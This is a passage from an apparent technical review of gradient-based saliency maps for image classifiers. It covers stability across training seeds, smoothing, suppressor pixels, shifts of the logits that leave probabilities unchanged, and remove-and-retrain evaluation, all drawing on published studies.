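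The method doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, although the six-channel encoding does. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert a trained network by halving each colour weight in its first layer and giving the complement the halved weight with the opposite sign. After the usual subtraction of the average colour, the network's outputs are exactly the same. Arya and colleagues drew coloured explanations for such networks but found them hard to interpret, because ordinary training doesn't make the weights resemble the image. The conversion also adds no information, because the two weights in each pair are always equal and opposite. The ratio between them, which gives B-cos drawings their shades, is therefore the same at every pixel.

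Arya and colleagues could get clear drawings by raising B to 2, removing the biases and training the network further. But this produces a different network, which may use colour differently from the original.

### Recent work on colour

There is little work from 2025 or 2026 on whether saliency maps can show that a classifier uses colour. The closest is the experiment by Clark and colleagues, which concerns lightness rather than hue.

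*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) studies networks that read heart recordings as images, and colours the traces according to values already visible in them. The colours add no information, so any effect on the maps must come from how the network processes them. One explanation it proposes is that filters trained on natural photographs respond weakly to a thin dark line on white and more strongly to a coloured one. If so, colouring an image could change its saliency map even when the colours add no information.

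Singh and colleagues' flower networks would allow a more direct test. Two of them are almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but on grey images one loses about 33 percentage points of accuracy and the other about 12. If the colour part of the gradient is a useful guide to reliance on colour, it should be clearly larger in the network that loses more accuracy.

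## Do networks trained from different random starts give the same map?

Retraining a classifier from a different random seed usually leaves its accuracy almost unchanged but gives a clearly different gradient map for the same photograph. An outline or a colour response in one network's map may therefore be missing from the map of an equally accurate network.

Stability across seeds is a separate demand from the weight randomisation test, in which a map should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. That test compares a trained network with an untrained one, whereas retraining gives two networks that have both learned the task. A procedure can satisfy one demand and fail the other:

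| Procedure | Changes when random weights replace trained ones | Stays the same across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | No | Yes |
| New random numbers every time | Yes | No |
| Accurate maps of networks that all use the stripes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate maps of networks that use different cues | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, maps can differ between seeds without any fault in the method. Whether the difference matters depends on the purpose. Someone debugging one zebra classifier wants the map of that network, including any features specific to its seed. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) consider a researcher who might train a classifier to predict from tissue images whether a tumour will respond to a drug, then read the saliency maps to find out which visible signs matter. For this purpose, any structure that depends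 on the seed is noise, because the seed has nothing to do with tumours.

### Thirty networks, one photograph

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, at 128 by 128 pixels. The copies differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training images, and all of them reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy on the validation images. For each validation image, they computed the input gradient of the logit in all 30 networks and then the signal-to-noise ratio:

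SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖.

Here μ is the average of the 30 maps, σ is their standard deviation at each pixel, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. For example, if a derivative is 3, −1, 2 and 0 in four networks, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 1.58, so the ratio is 0.63.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) averaged 0.59 over all validation images, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. If a derivative has this ratio and is normally distributed across networks, about 28% of networks will give it the opposite sign to its average. The SNR differed between classes but was unrelated to how well the networks predicted an image. For one photograph of a golf ball, two networks' maps highlighted areas that hardly overlapped. Woerl and colleagues picked that example for its variability, so it shows how large the disagreement can be rather than its typical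 size.

### What a ratio of 0.59 means for two maps

The SNR also gives an estimate of how similar two networks' maps are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two maps' lengths. It is 1 for maps that differ only by a positive constant factor and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Each network's map is the average map μ plus a deviation. If the deviations of two networks are independent, their products cancel on average and only ‖μ‖² remains in the sum. The squared length of each map is about ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². The expected similarity is therefore approximately

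‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = SNR² / (1 + SNR²).

For an SNR of 0.59, the similarity is 0.35 / 1.35, or about 0.26. This value is calculated rather than measured, and it is slightly too high because an average over 30 networks still contains some noise. Thirty maps of pure noise would have a measured SNR of about 1/√30, or 0.18. Correcting for this lowers the SNR to about 0.56 and the similarity to about 0.24.

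### Differences between methods

Woerl and colleagues also measured the SNR for other methods and for two larger networks. The methods included DeepLIFT, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates each input's contribution by averaging over combinations of the others. LIME fits a simple model to the network's scores for copies of the image with parts hidden. The version of SmoothGrad they tested smooths Integrated Gradients instead of the raw gradient. The last column applies the formula above to the ResNet18 results.

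| Method (Imagenette) | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Estimated similarity, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.58 |
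| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 0.85 |

Only Grad-CAM had a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) above 1. On CIFAR-10, the input gradient scored 0.44–0.56 and top-layer Grad-CAM scored 0.82–1.59. SHAP had the lowest SNR on both datasets, but Woerl and colleagues don't conclude that it is a bad method. A map that singles out exactly what one network uses could make the differences between networks more visible.

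Grad-CAM's lead is partly an effect of its final ReLU, which leaves no negative values. Maps filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289 at each pixel. Their SNR would be 1.73, higher than most values in the table, even though the maps would have nothing in common except being positive. The SNR that random maps would give for Grad-CAM is hard to know because it depends on how many of the values are zero. If each map contained a 1 at a random quarter of the positions and 0 elsewhere, the SNR would be only 0.58. Subtracting each map's average before computing the SNR would remove most of the problem.

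The same caution applies to gradient maps that use absolute values, such as those of Simonyan and colleagues. If two networks had unrelated, normally distributed gradients, their signed maps would have a similarity of 0, but their absolute maps would have a similarity of 2/π, or about 0.64. But signed comparisons can be too strict, because two networks may be sensitive to the same part of a zebra and differ only in the signs at individual pixels. Woerl and colleagues therefore also used SSIM and inspected the maps by eye. The methods ranked similarly under SSIM, except that LIME did somewhat worse.

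### Starting weights or batch order

Woerl and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks from identical starting weights, so that the networks differed only because of randomness during training, such as the image order. The average SNR was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the starting weights also varied. The highlighted areas were still in different places from network to network.

These two figures give a rough estimate of how much the starting weights matter. By the formula above, the expected similarity is 0.33 between networks with different starts and 0.41 between networks with the same start. If a typical map has a squared length of 1, the average map across networks accounts for 0.33 of it, the starting weights for 0.08, and the rest of training for 0.59. The starting weights would then explain only about an eighth of the variation between networks (0.08 of the remaining 0.67). This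 fraction is uncertain because the estimate assumes that the chosen starting weights were typical, and because the SNR of ResNet18 was 0.589 in one experiment and 0.694 in another.

Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024), in *Great Minds Think Alike*, measured the similarities directly, using 100 networks for each of two sets of starting weights:

| Starting weights | Order of training images | Average cosine similarity |
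|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | 0.075 |
| Different | Same | 0.076 |
| Same | Different | 0.086–0.088 |

Sharing the order alone had no effect, and sharing the starting weights had only a small one. Training probably amplifies small early differences, so two networks diverge unless their training is identical.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, also varied dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each source of randomness and compared the most important features only where two networks predicted the same class. On tables of numbers, those features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied. The source of randomness made less difference on images, where the raw gradient was one of the methods used. Reusing the same starting weights is therefore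 unlikely to make image maps reproducible.

Other training choices also affect the SNR. Woerl and colleagues repeated the main experiment with plain stochastic gradient descent, which is simpler and slower, to check whether their accelerated training procedure had caused the noise. The SNR was 0.79 instead of 0.59. They consider these values similar, although the estimated similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.38. Using a different kind of normalisation layer changed the SNR only from 0.694 to 0.702.

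### Width, depth and nonlinearity

Woerl and colleagues used FashionMNIST, where training many small networks takes little compute, to study the effect of architecture. They varied the number of filters per layer from 4 to 128 and the number of convolutional layers from one to four, added or removed ReLUs and max pooling, and trained 20 networks for each combination.

Wider networks had a higher SNR, roughly in proportion to the square root of the width. This would be expected if a wide network averages many partly independent paths from the pixels to the score. Deeper networks had a lower SNR, and adding ReLUs or max pooling lowered it sharply. The linear networks with one layer, or with two layers and average pooling, had by far the highest SNR.

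Training the simplest linear classifier is a convex problem, so the error has no separate valleys where different runs could end up. All seeds therefore lead to nearly the same weights, and since the gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, they also give nearly the same map. A network with ReLUs, however, has many different solutions with similar accuracy. VGG19 was about as noisy as the other networks even with a smooth replacement for the ReLU, so the ReLU's sharp corner isn't essential to the noise.

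Wang and colleagues studied width on a larger scale, with ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They trained 100 networks at each of five widths to almost zero training error. Two networks' gradients were more similar when either network was wider. The gradients of untrained networks had a similarity of about zero at every width, so the trend comes from training.

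A narrow network even resembled a wide one more than it resembled another narrow one. Wang and colleagues explain this by the average direction of the gradient, which was almost the same at all widths. Wide networks lie closer to that direction. If ρ(k₁, k₂) is the average similarity between networks of widths k₁ and k₂, then

ρ(k₁, k₂) ≈ √(ρ(k₁, k₁) · ρ(k₂, k₂)).

Suppose two narrow networks have a similarity of 0.04 and two wide ones have a similarity of 0.16. The formula gives 0.08 for a narrow network paired with a wide one, twice the similarity of the two narrow networks.

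The two studies agree about width, but Wang and colleagues describe their trend as one of "capacity", which also includes depth. When they separately tested networks with one to five layers of equal width, those of similar depth had the most similar gradients, and similarity did not simply rise with depth as it did with width. Woerl and colleagues found that the input gradient was noisier in ResNet101 than in ResNet18 on both datasets, but top-layer Grad-CAM on Imagenette was more stable in ResNet101. A larger network therefore does not always give more reproducible maps.

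The level of agreement also differs between the studies. Woerl and colleagues' SNR of 0.555 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 implies a similarity of about 0.24, three times the 0.075 that Wang and colleagues measured in their comparison of starting weights. Differences in width and training may explain this. A similarity of 0.075 is small but more than chance would typically produce, since the similarity between two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image is typically only 0.018 away from zero. Vision transformers followed the same trend with width, but their gradients were much more scattered than those of the convolutional networks.

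### Averaging over networks

Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of n independently trained networks, which leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by √n. With 30 networks, the SNR of ResNet18's input gradient rises from 0.59 to about 3.2, and two such averages from separate groups of networks would have an expected similarity of 0.91. To reach 0.9, each average needs about 26 networks for the input gradient, 60 for SHAP and two for top-layer Grad-CAM. These figures are calculated from the table, so Grad-CAM's still benefits from its maps having only positive values.

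The average is also the exact gradient of a classifier that averages the logits of the 30 networks, though not of any single network, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, found that combining networks in this general way doubled the agreement between their attributions on average, by their main measures.

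The averaged map is less helpful to someone who uses only one of the networks. At an SNR of 0.59, a single network's map has an expected similarity of only 0.51 to the average. The part of its gradient that differs from the average is a real property of that network, and averaging removes it.

Woerl and colleagues point out that averaging maps over seeds removes the influence of the random start but keeps other influences that don't come from the photographs, such as the architecture. Wang and colleagues found that the average directions were nearly identical among ordinary convolutional networks and among ResNets, but they regard the direction as mostly a property of the architecture. A researcher looking for signs of disease would therefore need to check whether a structure in the averaged map also appears with other architectures.

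### Averaging over noisy images

Training 30 networks takes a lot of compute, whereas SmoothGrad needs only one network and averages its maps over many noisy copies of the image. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) examines whether this averaging also makes maps more stable between training runs.

The two-pixel network from earlier shows why it might. Its score is S = 3·ReLU(2a − b) − 4·ReLU(b − a), and the second ReLU switches on when b exceeds a. Suppose that after retraining, this happens at slightly different places, when b − a exceeds 0.02 in one network and −0.02 in another. For an image with a = b = 0.8:

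| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| Gradient | (6, −3) | (10, −7) |
| Average gradient with noise of 0.1 | (7.8, −4.8) | (8.2, −5.2) |

The scores differ by only 3%, but the derivatives differ by 4. With noise, each network's second ReLU is on for roughly half of the copies, and the difference between the averaged derivatives shrinks to about 0.45, but neither average equals its own network's gradient.

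Ye and Farnia prove upper bounds for smoothing's effects on stability and fidelity. The stability bound limits how much a map changes when one training image is replaced. For the raw gradient, this bound falls as the training set grows and rises with the number of training steps. Smoothing multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the noise gets stronger, although generally more slowly than in inverse proportion. The fidelity bound limits the difference between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, and it grows in direct proportion to the strength of the noise. Upper bounds limit the errors but don't determine their actual size, so the trade-off also needs to be studied with experiments.

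In their main experiments, Ye and Farnia trained two networks, each on a separate half of the training images. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance between the two networks' maps fell steadily as the smoothing noise increased, while the smoothed maps moved further from the unsmoothed ones. The fall in distance is weak evidence on its own, because smoothing also shrinks the maps by making positive and negative slopes cancel, and two maps that shrink towards zero get closer together.

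Comparing the 500 most important pixels in each map avoids this problem because it depends only on how the pixels rank. Ye and Farnia divided the number of pixels in both top-500 sets by the number in either set. The table shows this overlap and SSIM on ImageNet, before and after smoothing with noise of 15% of the pixel range.

| Networks compared | Method | SSIM | Overlap of top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
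| ResNet50, different training images | Raw gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| ResNet50, different training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | Raw gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin | Raw gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
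| Swin and ConvNeXt | Raw gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap between raw gradient maps from networks trained on different images, to 0.122. At that overlap, two maps still share only about 109 of their 500 top pixels, up from 57 without smoothing. Chance would give about five in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Grad-CAM maps differ similarly in their most important positions. Their SSIM is high anyway, probably because SSIM is biased towards smooth maps.

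Woerl and colleagues' results are less favourable to smoothing. Compared with Integrated Gradients alone, their smoothed version had a higher SNR for all three networks on CIFAR-10 but a lower one on Imagenette, in some cases only slightly. They used only 50 images for the smoothed version and a different measure from Ye and Farnia, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Both studies indicate that smoothing leaves most of the disagreement in place, so a clean-looking SmoothGrad map shouldn't count as reproducible until someone has retrained the network and compared the maps.

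### Regions and rankings that survive retraining

Conclusions about large regions and whole datasets can be stable even when individual maps are not. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) sought to detect classifiers that rely on misleading cues. One of their examples is a hair-colour classifier that could learn to use gender instead, because almost all the blond people in its training photographs were women.

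Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, divides every map into blocks, ranks the blocks by average importance within each image, and takes each block's median rank over the test images. It does this for three networks: the suspect classifier, a gender classifier, and a hair-colour classifier with more balanced training data. It then measures how closely the first two rankings agree beyond what the third can explain. For a ResNet50 trained on the unbalanced face photographs, this correlation was 0.96. The correlations stayed much the same when the researchers retrained all three networks from several seeds.

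This stability comes partly from combining the pixels in each block, which cancels fine-grained variation, and from taking the median over a thousand test images, which cancels variation specific to single photographs. We can therefore infer little about the pixel-level maps of one image. The main experiments used Grad-CAM, which is already coarse, and all the networks started from the same kind of ImageNet-pretrained weights, which probably made them more alike than networks trained from scratch. The faces were also roughly aligned, so a block near the mouth covered the same feature in most photographs, which would not be true of zebras in arbitrary poses.

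Rankings of saliency methods can also stay consistent after retraining. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared Grad-CAM and several related methods. For each method, they took the maps for a network's two most probable classes and measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped. Less overlap means the method distinguishes better between classes. When they retrained DenseNet-201, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 from five seeds, the ranking of the methods remained consistent.

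They concluded that class-specific maps are a stable property of this architecture. But in a version trained on ImageNet, most methods' maps were no longer class-specific when they came from a nearby normalisation layer instead of the last convolution. So a finding that holds across seeds can still depend on the researcher's other choices, such as the layer.

### Different features or different slopes

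If two equally accurate networks have different maps for the same photograph of a zebra, one might rely on the zebra's head and the other on its flank. Or both might rely on the whole animal in the same way, and the maps might differ only because the networks' scores have different slopes at that photograph.

Black and colleagues proved that a classifier's labels place almost no restriction on its gradients. They take a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of its score, and an unrelated bounded function g. In each region where the classifier gives one label, they shift g up or down by a constant until its sign matches that label. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so the new classifier gives the same labels as the original but has the gradient of g everywhere except close to the boundaries between classes.

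The theorem shows what is possible, not what training usually produces. It also guarantees only that the two classifiers give the same labels, so their scores can be very different. If their scores are similar, their average slopes over long distances must be similar too. Suppose two networks' scores never differ by more than 0.1 along a straight path from one image to another. Their average slopes along the path can then differ by at most 0.2 divided by its length, which is 20 for a length of 0.01 but only 0.2 for a length of 1. Differences in slope should therefore shrink as the changes to the image get larger, while differences in the features the networks use should remain. Some of the difference between logit maps may also come from an amount that a network adds equally to all its logits, which doesn't affect its probabilities.

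Existing results suggest that both explanations are partly true. LIME, which hides whole parts of an image, had a higher SNR than the input gradient in all of Woerl and colleagues' networks, as one would expect if some of the disagreement comes from differences in local slopes. But LIME's SNR stayed below 1, so networks may also respond differently to large changes. LIME's random sampling could account for some of that noise.

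After viewing many maps in sequence, Woerl and colleagues suspect that different networks partly focus on different features of the same class. They also generated images that maximise a class's logit. Images made with the gradients of 20 networks seemed to show more complete objects than those made with one network, which fits the idea that each network learns only some of the available features. Both observations rely on visual judgement.

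The part of the gradient that networks share seems to reflect behaviour they have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged the gradients of many networks and changed images by a small step in the direction that, according to this average, should lower the correct class's score. These steps lowered the score in other networks more effectively than steps based on a single network's gradient. The result concerns only small changes and doesn't show which visual properties the networks need.

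A more direct experiment would cover the regions on which two networks' maps disagree. Suppose network A's map highlights a zebra's head and network B's map highlights its flank. The possible results, with invented numbers, are:

| Explanation | A: head covered | A: flank covered | B: head covered | B: flank covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different features | Logit falls by 5 | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1 | Falls by 5 |
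| Different slopes only | Falls by 3 | Falls by 3 | Falls by 3 | Falls by 3 |

The experimenter would need to use many images and cover the regions in several ways, because an unnatural grey patch might disturb the two networks differently. Repeating the test with the stripes removed but the outline intact would show whether the networks use texture differently.

Martins (2021), in *Interpretability of deep neural networks at the model level*, used a suitable design for the first part. The networks classified cartoon faces in four tasks, such as recognising glasses or facial hair. For each task, Martins trained 200 networks of each of three architectures and computed gradient maps and occlusion maps for 1,000 images. An occlusion map records how the output changes when a square covers each part of the image. If the networks' occlusion maps agree much better than their gradient maps, the networks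 differ mainly in their slopes. The maps would have to be equally coarse, because blurring alone can make gradient maps look more alike. Apicella and colleagues also use occlusion, but they caution that even low agreement between maps isn't conclusive evidence that two networks work by different mechanisms.

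## Does a large gradient mean that the classifier relies on that pixel?

A large gradient means that the score is sensitive to a pixel, but not necessarily that the classifier would make more mistakes without the pixel or that the pixel contains evidence about the class. Researchers test these further claims by building images whose relevant pixels they know in advance, or by removing the pixels a map ranks highest.

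### Benchmarks with known answers

The designers of recent benchmarks disagree about which pixels a correct saliency map should highlight. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Only the shape determines the class, so the paper counts any importance given to the background as an error. It points out that this rule can't be applied to ordinary photographs, because a network may recognise a bird partly from its surroundings.

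That answer comes only from the images, not from the network. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that equally good models can work in different ways, so answers derived from artificial data are reliable only when the data is paired with handcrafted models. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises a similar objection to several benchmarks for tabular data. Handcrafted models solve this problem, but saliency methods may behave differently on trained networks.

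In their watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues instead varied what the networks learned. They trained one group of networks on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, a second group on photographs in which half of each species had it, and a third on photographs without it. The first group learned to use the watermark, as its performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance) when the watermark no longer depended on the species.

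The watermarked area received only slightly more importance in the first group than in the second, although it should have received much more if importance reflected this reliance. In all three groups, the area got roughly twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. For the first two groups, the watermark's presence explained 61–70% of the variation in this measure, and the training explained 2–3%. The five methods again did not include the raw gradient.

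The high importance in the other two groups may be correct. A network in the second group may need to detect the watermark to recognize the animal behind it. The third group never learned to ignore watermarks, and its performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the images had one. These effects make the results harder to interpret, but they don't explain why learning to use the watermark as a clue made so little difference.

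### A pixel that cancels noise

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, analyse a pair of pixels like the suppressor example above, in which the second pixel has a large gradient but contains no information about the class. Each image is

x = s · (1, 0) + d · (1, 1),

where s is the signal that determines the right answer, and d is a distractor that varies independently of it, such as a change in lighting. The first pixel contains s + d and the second contains only d.

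| Signal s | Distractor d | First pixel | Second pixel | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The first pixel isn't enough on its own, because its value can be higher when the signal is −1 than when it is 1. The right weights are again (1, −1), so both pixels are equally bright in the saliency map.

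The uninformative pixel can even be the brighter one in the saliency map. If the distractor reached the second pixel at a quarter of its strength in the first, the classifier would have to multiply the second pixel by −4 to cancel it, giving weights of (1, −4). *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that the weight on such a pixel can be arbitrarily large.

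Kindermans and colleagues call the weights, (1, −1), the filter. They call the direction in which the image changes with the signal, (1, 0), the pattern. Finding the pattern requires data as well as weights. Dividing each pixel's covariance with the output by the output's variance gives 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the noise has no structure that the classifier could cancel.

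Kindermans and colleagues tested whether this matters in a deep network by examining individual units in a trained VGG-16. They subtracted an estimate of the signal from each unit's input, then measured how well a linear formula could still predict the unit's output from the remainder. The better the estimate, the less accurate this prediction should be. Estimates based on the unit's weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but did little better than random directions in higher layers. Estimates based on patterns in the data removed much more of the information.

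This is good evidence that a unit's weights often differ from the pattern it detects. It is less direct evidence about saliency maps, because the gradient with respect to the pixels combines the weights of many units and layers.

### Does the classifier use the second pixel?

In the two-pixel example, the answer depends on what one changes:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The second pixel rises by 1 | The score falls by 1 |
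| The distractor rises by 1, so both pixels rise | The score stays the same |
| The second pixel always has its average value | The classifier makes more errors |

Suppose the signal is 1 or −1 equally often, and the distractor is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier is always right with both pixels, but only 69% accurate if the second pixel is fixed at its average, and retraining on the first pixel alone can't improve on that. The classifier therefore relies on the second pixel, in the sense that its accuracy falls without it. The example instead refutes the inference that a bright pixel must contain evidence for the class.

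Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the correct answer. The raw gradient and Integrated Gradients both violate this condition. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to interpret a reading. A researcher who concluded from the importance of age that it affects the disease would be wrong. Haufe and colleagues also warn that high importance for a protected attribute, such as gender, may mean only that the model uses it to correct other measurements.

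However, an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs would be right to include age. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reach a similar conclusion about Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. They argue that whether to describe the model or the data depends on the application, and find that different versions of Shapley values work better for credit risk and for biological discovery. Choosing by application seems more reasonable than requiring every method to ignore noise-cancelling inputs.

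The choice also affects benchmark scores. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it is associated with the answer, and reports that many popular methods perform poorly when the data contain noise-cancelling variables. XAI-TRIS applies the same standard to nonlinear problems. The *Where's Waldo?* benchmark could also give a low score to an accurate map of a network that uses the background to cancel clutter.

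### Adding the same function to every logit

More seriously, a pixel can have a large gradient even when the classifier's probabilities don't depend on it, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The cause is the weakness of logits that Lerma and Lucas describe. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logits' gradients in any way without changing the probabilities.

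Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and a network has the logits z₁ = 3a and z₂ = a. A second network adds −3a + 5b to both:

| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 3a | 5b |
| z₂ | a | −2a + 5b |
| Gradient of z₁ for (a, b) | (3, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of z₂ for (a, b) | (1, 0) | (−2, 5) |
| z₁ − z₂ | 2a | 2a |
| Gradient of z₁ − z₂ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability of class 1 at a = 1 | 88% | 88% |

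The two networks give the same probabilities for every image. But for class 1, the first network's saliency map marks only pixel a, and the second's marks only pixel b. Deleting b would not change either network's predictions.

The gradient of the logit difference is immune because the added function g cancels:

∇(z₁ + g) − ∇(z₂ + g) = ∇z₁ − ∇z₂.

With more classes, subtracting the average of all the logits from the chosen one also removes g. The gradients of the probabilities don't depend on g either.

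*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. After the network was altered, the Grad-CAM maps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner instead of the football they were supposed to locate. The maps computed from probabilities stayed the same.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a case as extreme as that deliberately altered network. With plain gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weights sum to zero across classes, so the average of the class weights stays at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. With 1,000 classes, this average is small from the start, so the function shared by all logits is probably modest in most networks. Logit differences are still worth using because they easily remove this shared function, which comes partly from the random seed.

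Using a logit difference doesn't solve every problem, because a score can contain tiny, rapid ripples that greatly change its gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret add ε · sin(mx) to a network's training loss. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10. The same ripple could occur in a logit difference. Srinivas later describes the general problem in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, where he notes that models with matching predictions can have very different gradients and recommends training models to be smoother. Black and colleagues' theorem also illustrates this problem.

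### The generative model inside a classifier

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that they often resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by treating the logits as a generative model, which describes how likely different images are. They define the joint probability density of an image x and a class i as

p(x, i) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives back the ordinary softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, then

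∇ log p(x | i) = ∇zᵢ(x).

On this reading, the logit gradient for "zebra" shows how to make the image more typical of zebras according to the implicit model, but not necessarily what separates zebras from horses. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes which images count as typical without changing how the classifier chooses between classes. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look meaningful when the implicit model happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

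They tested this with four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. One had an extra training goal called score matching, which brings the implicit model closer to the real images. Another had a goal that moves the implicit model further away. A third had a penalty on large gradients. To judge the implicit models, they generated images from each network's gradients and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

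| Network | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least relevant and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least with the maps from the score-matched and penalised networks, and most with those from the network with the opposite goal. This was also true when they used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. So gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying the pixels it didn't need.

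The results fit the hypothesis, but the gradient penalty produced the best generated images even though it isn't designed to model images, so smoothness may be the more basic cause. The success of borrowed maps also shows that a map can score well on pixel-removal tests by finding the object, whether or not it describes the network under test.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers unless the network was trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. This advice is stricter than the shift argument requires, because the shift cancels when the gradient is taken of the difference between two logits, which needs no retraining.

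### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing pixels from a photograph also makes it unlike the training data, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on ImageNet in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

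Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy on altered test images.

Removing the pixels that a good saliency map ranks highest should reduce the classifier's accuracy the most. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs. On all three, removing the pixels ranked highest by the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. The three methods also did no better than an edge detector.

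The signs of the values account for part of this failure. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking the pixels, all three methods became slightly better than random. Squaring can change the order only if some values are negative, so the original ranking must have used signed values, placing a derivative of −0.9, for example, below one of 0.1. Maps such as those of Simonyan and colleagues use absolute values, which give the same order as squares, so it is fairer to describe them as slightly better than random.

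Ranking pixels for removal by their average squared gradient over 15 noisy copies of each image worked far better than removing pixels at random, as did ranking them by the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the signed gradients, did worse than a single gradient. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

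### Retraining tests the data as well as the classifier

ROAR tests newly trained networks, not the network that produced the maps. If a classifier recognises zebras only by their heads, an accurate map marks the head. Once the head is removed, a new network can learn to recognise zebras by the stripes on the flank, so the accurate map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features. They remove pixels in several stages partly to find the point where no substitute remains.

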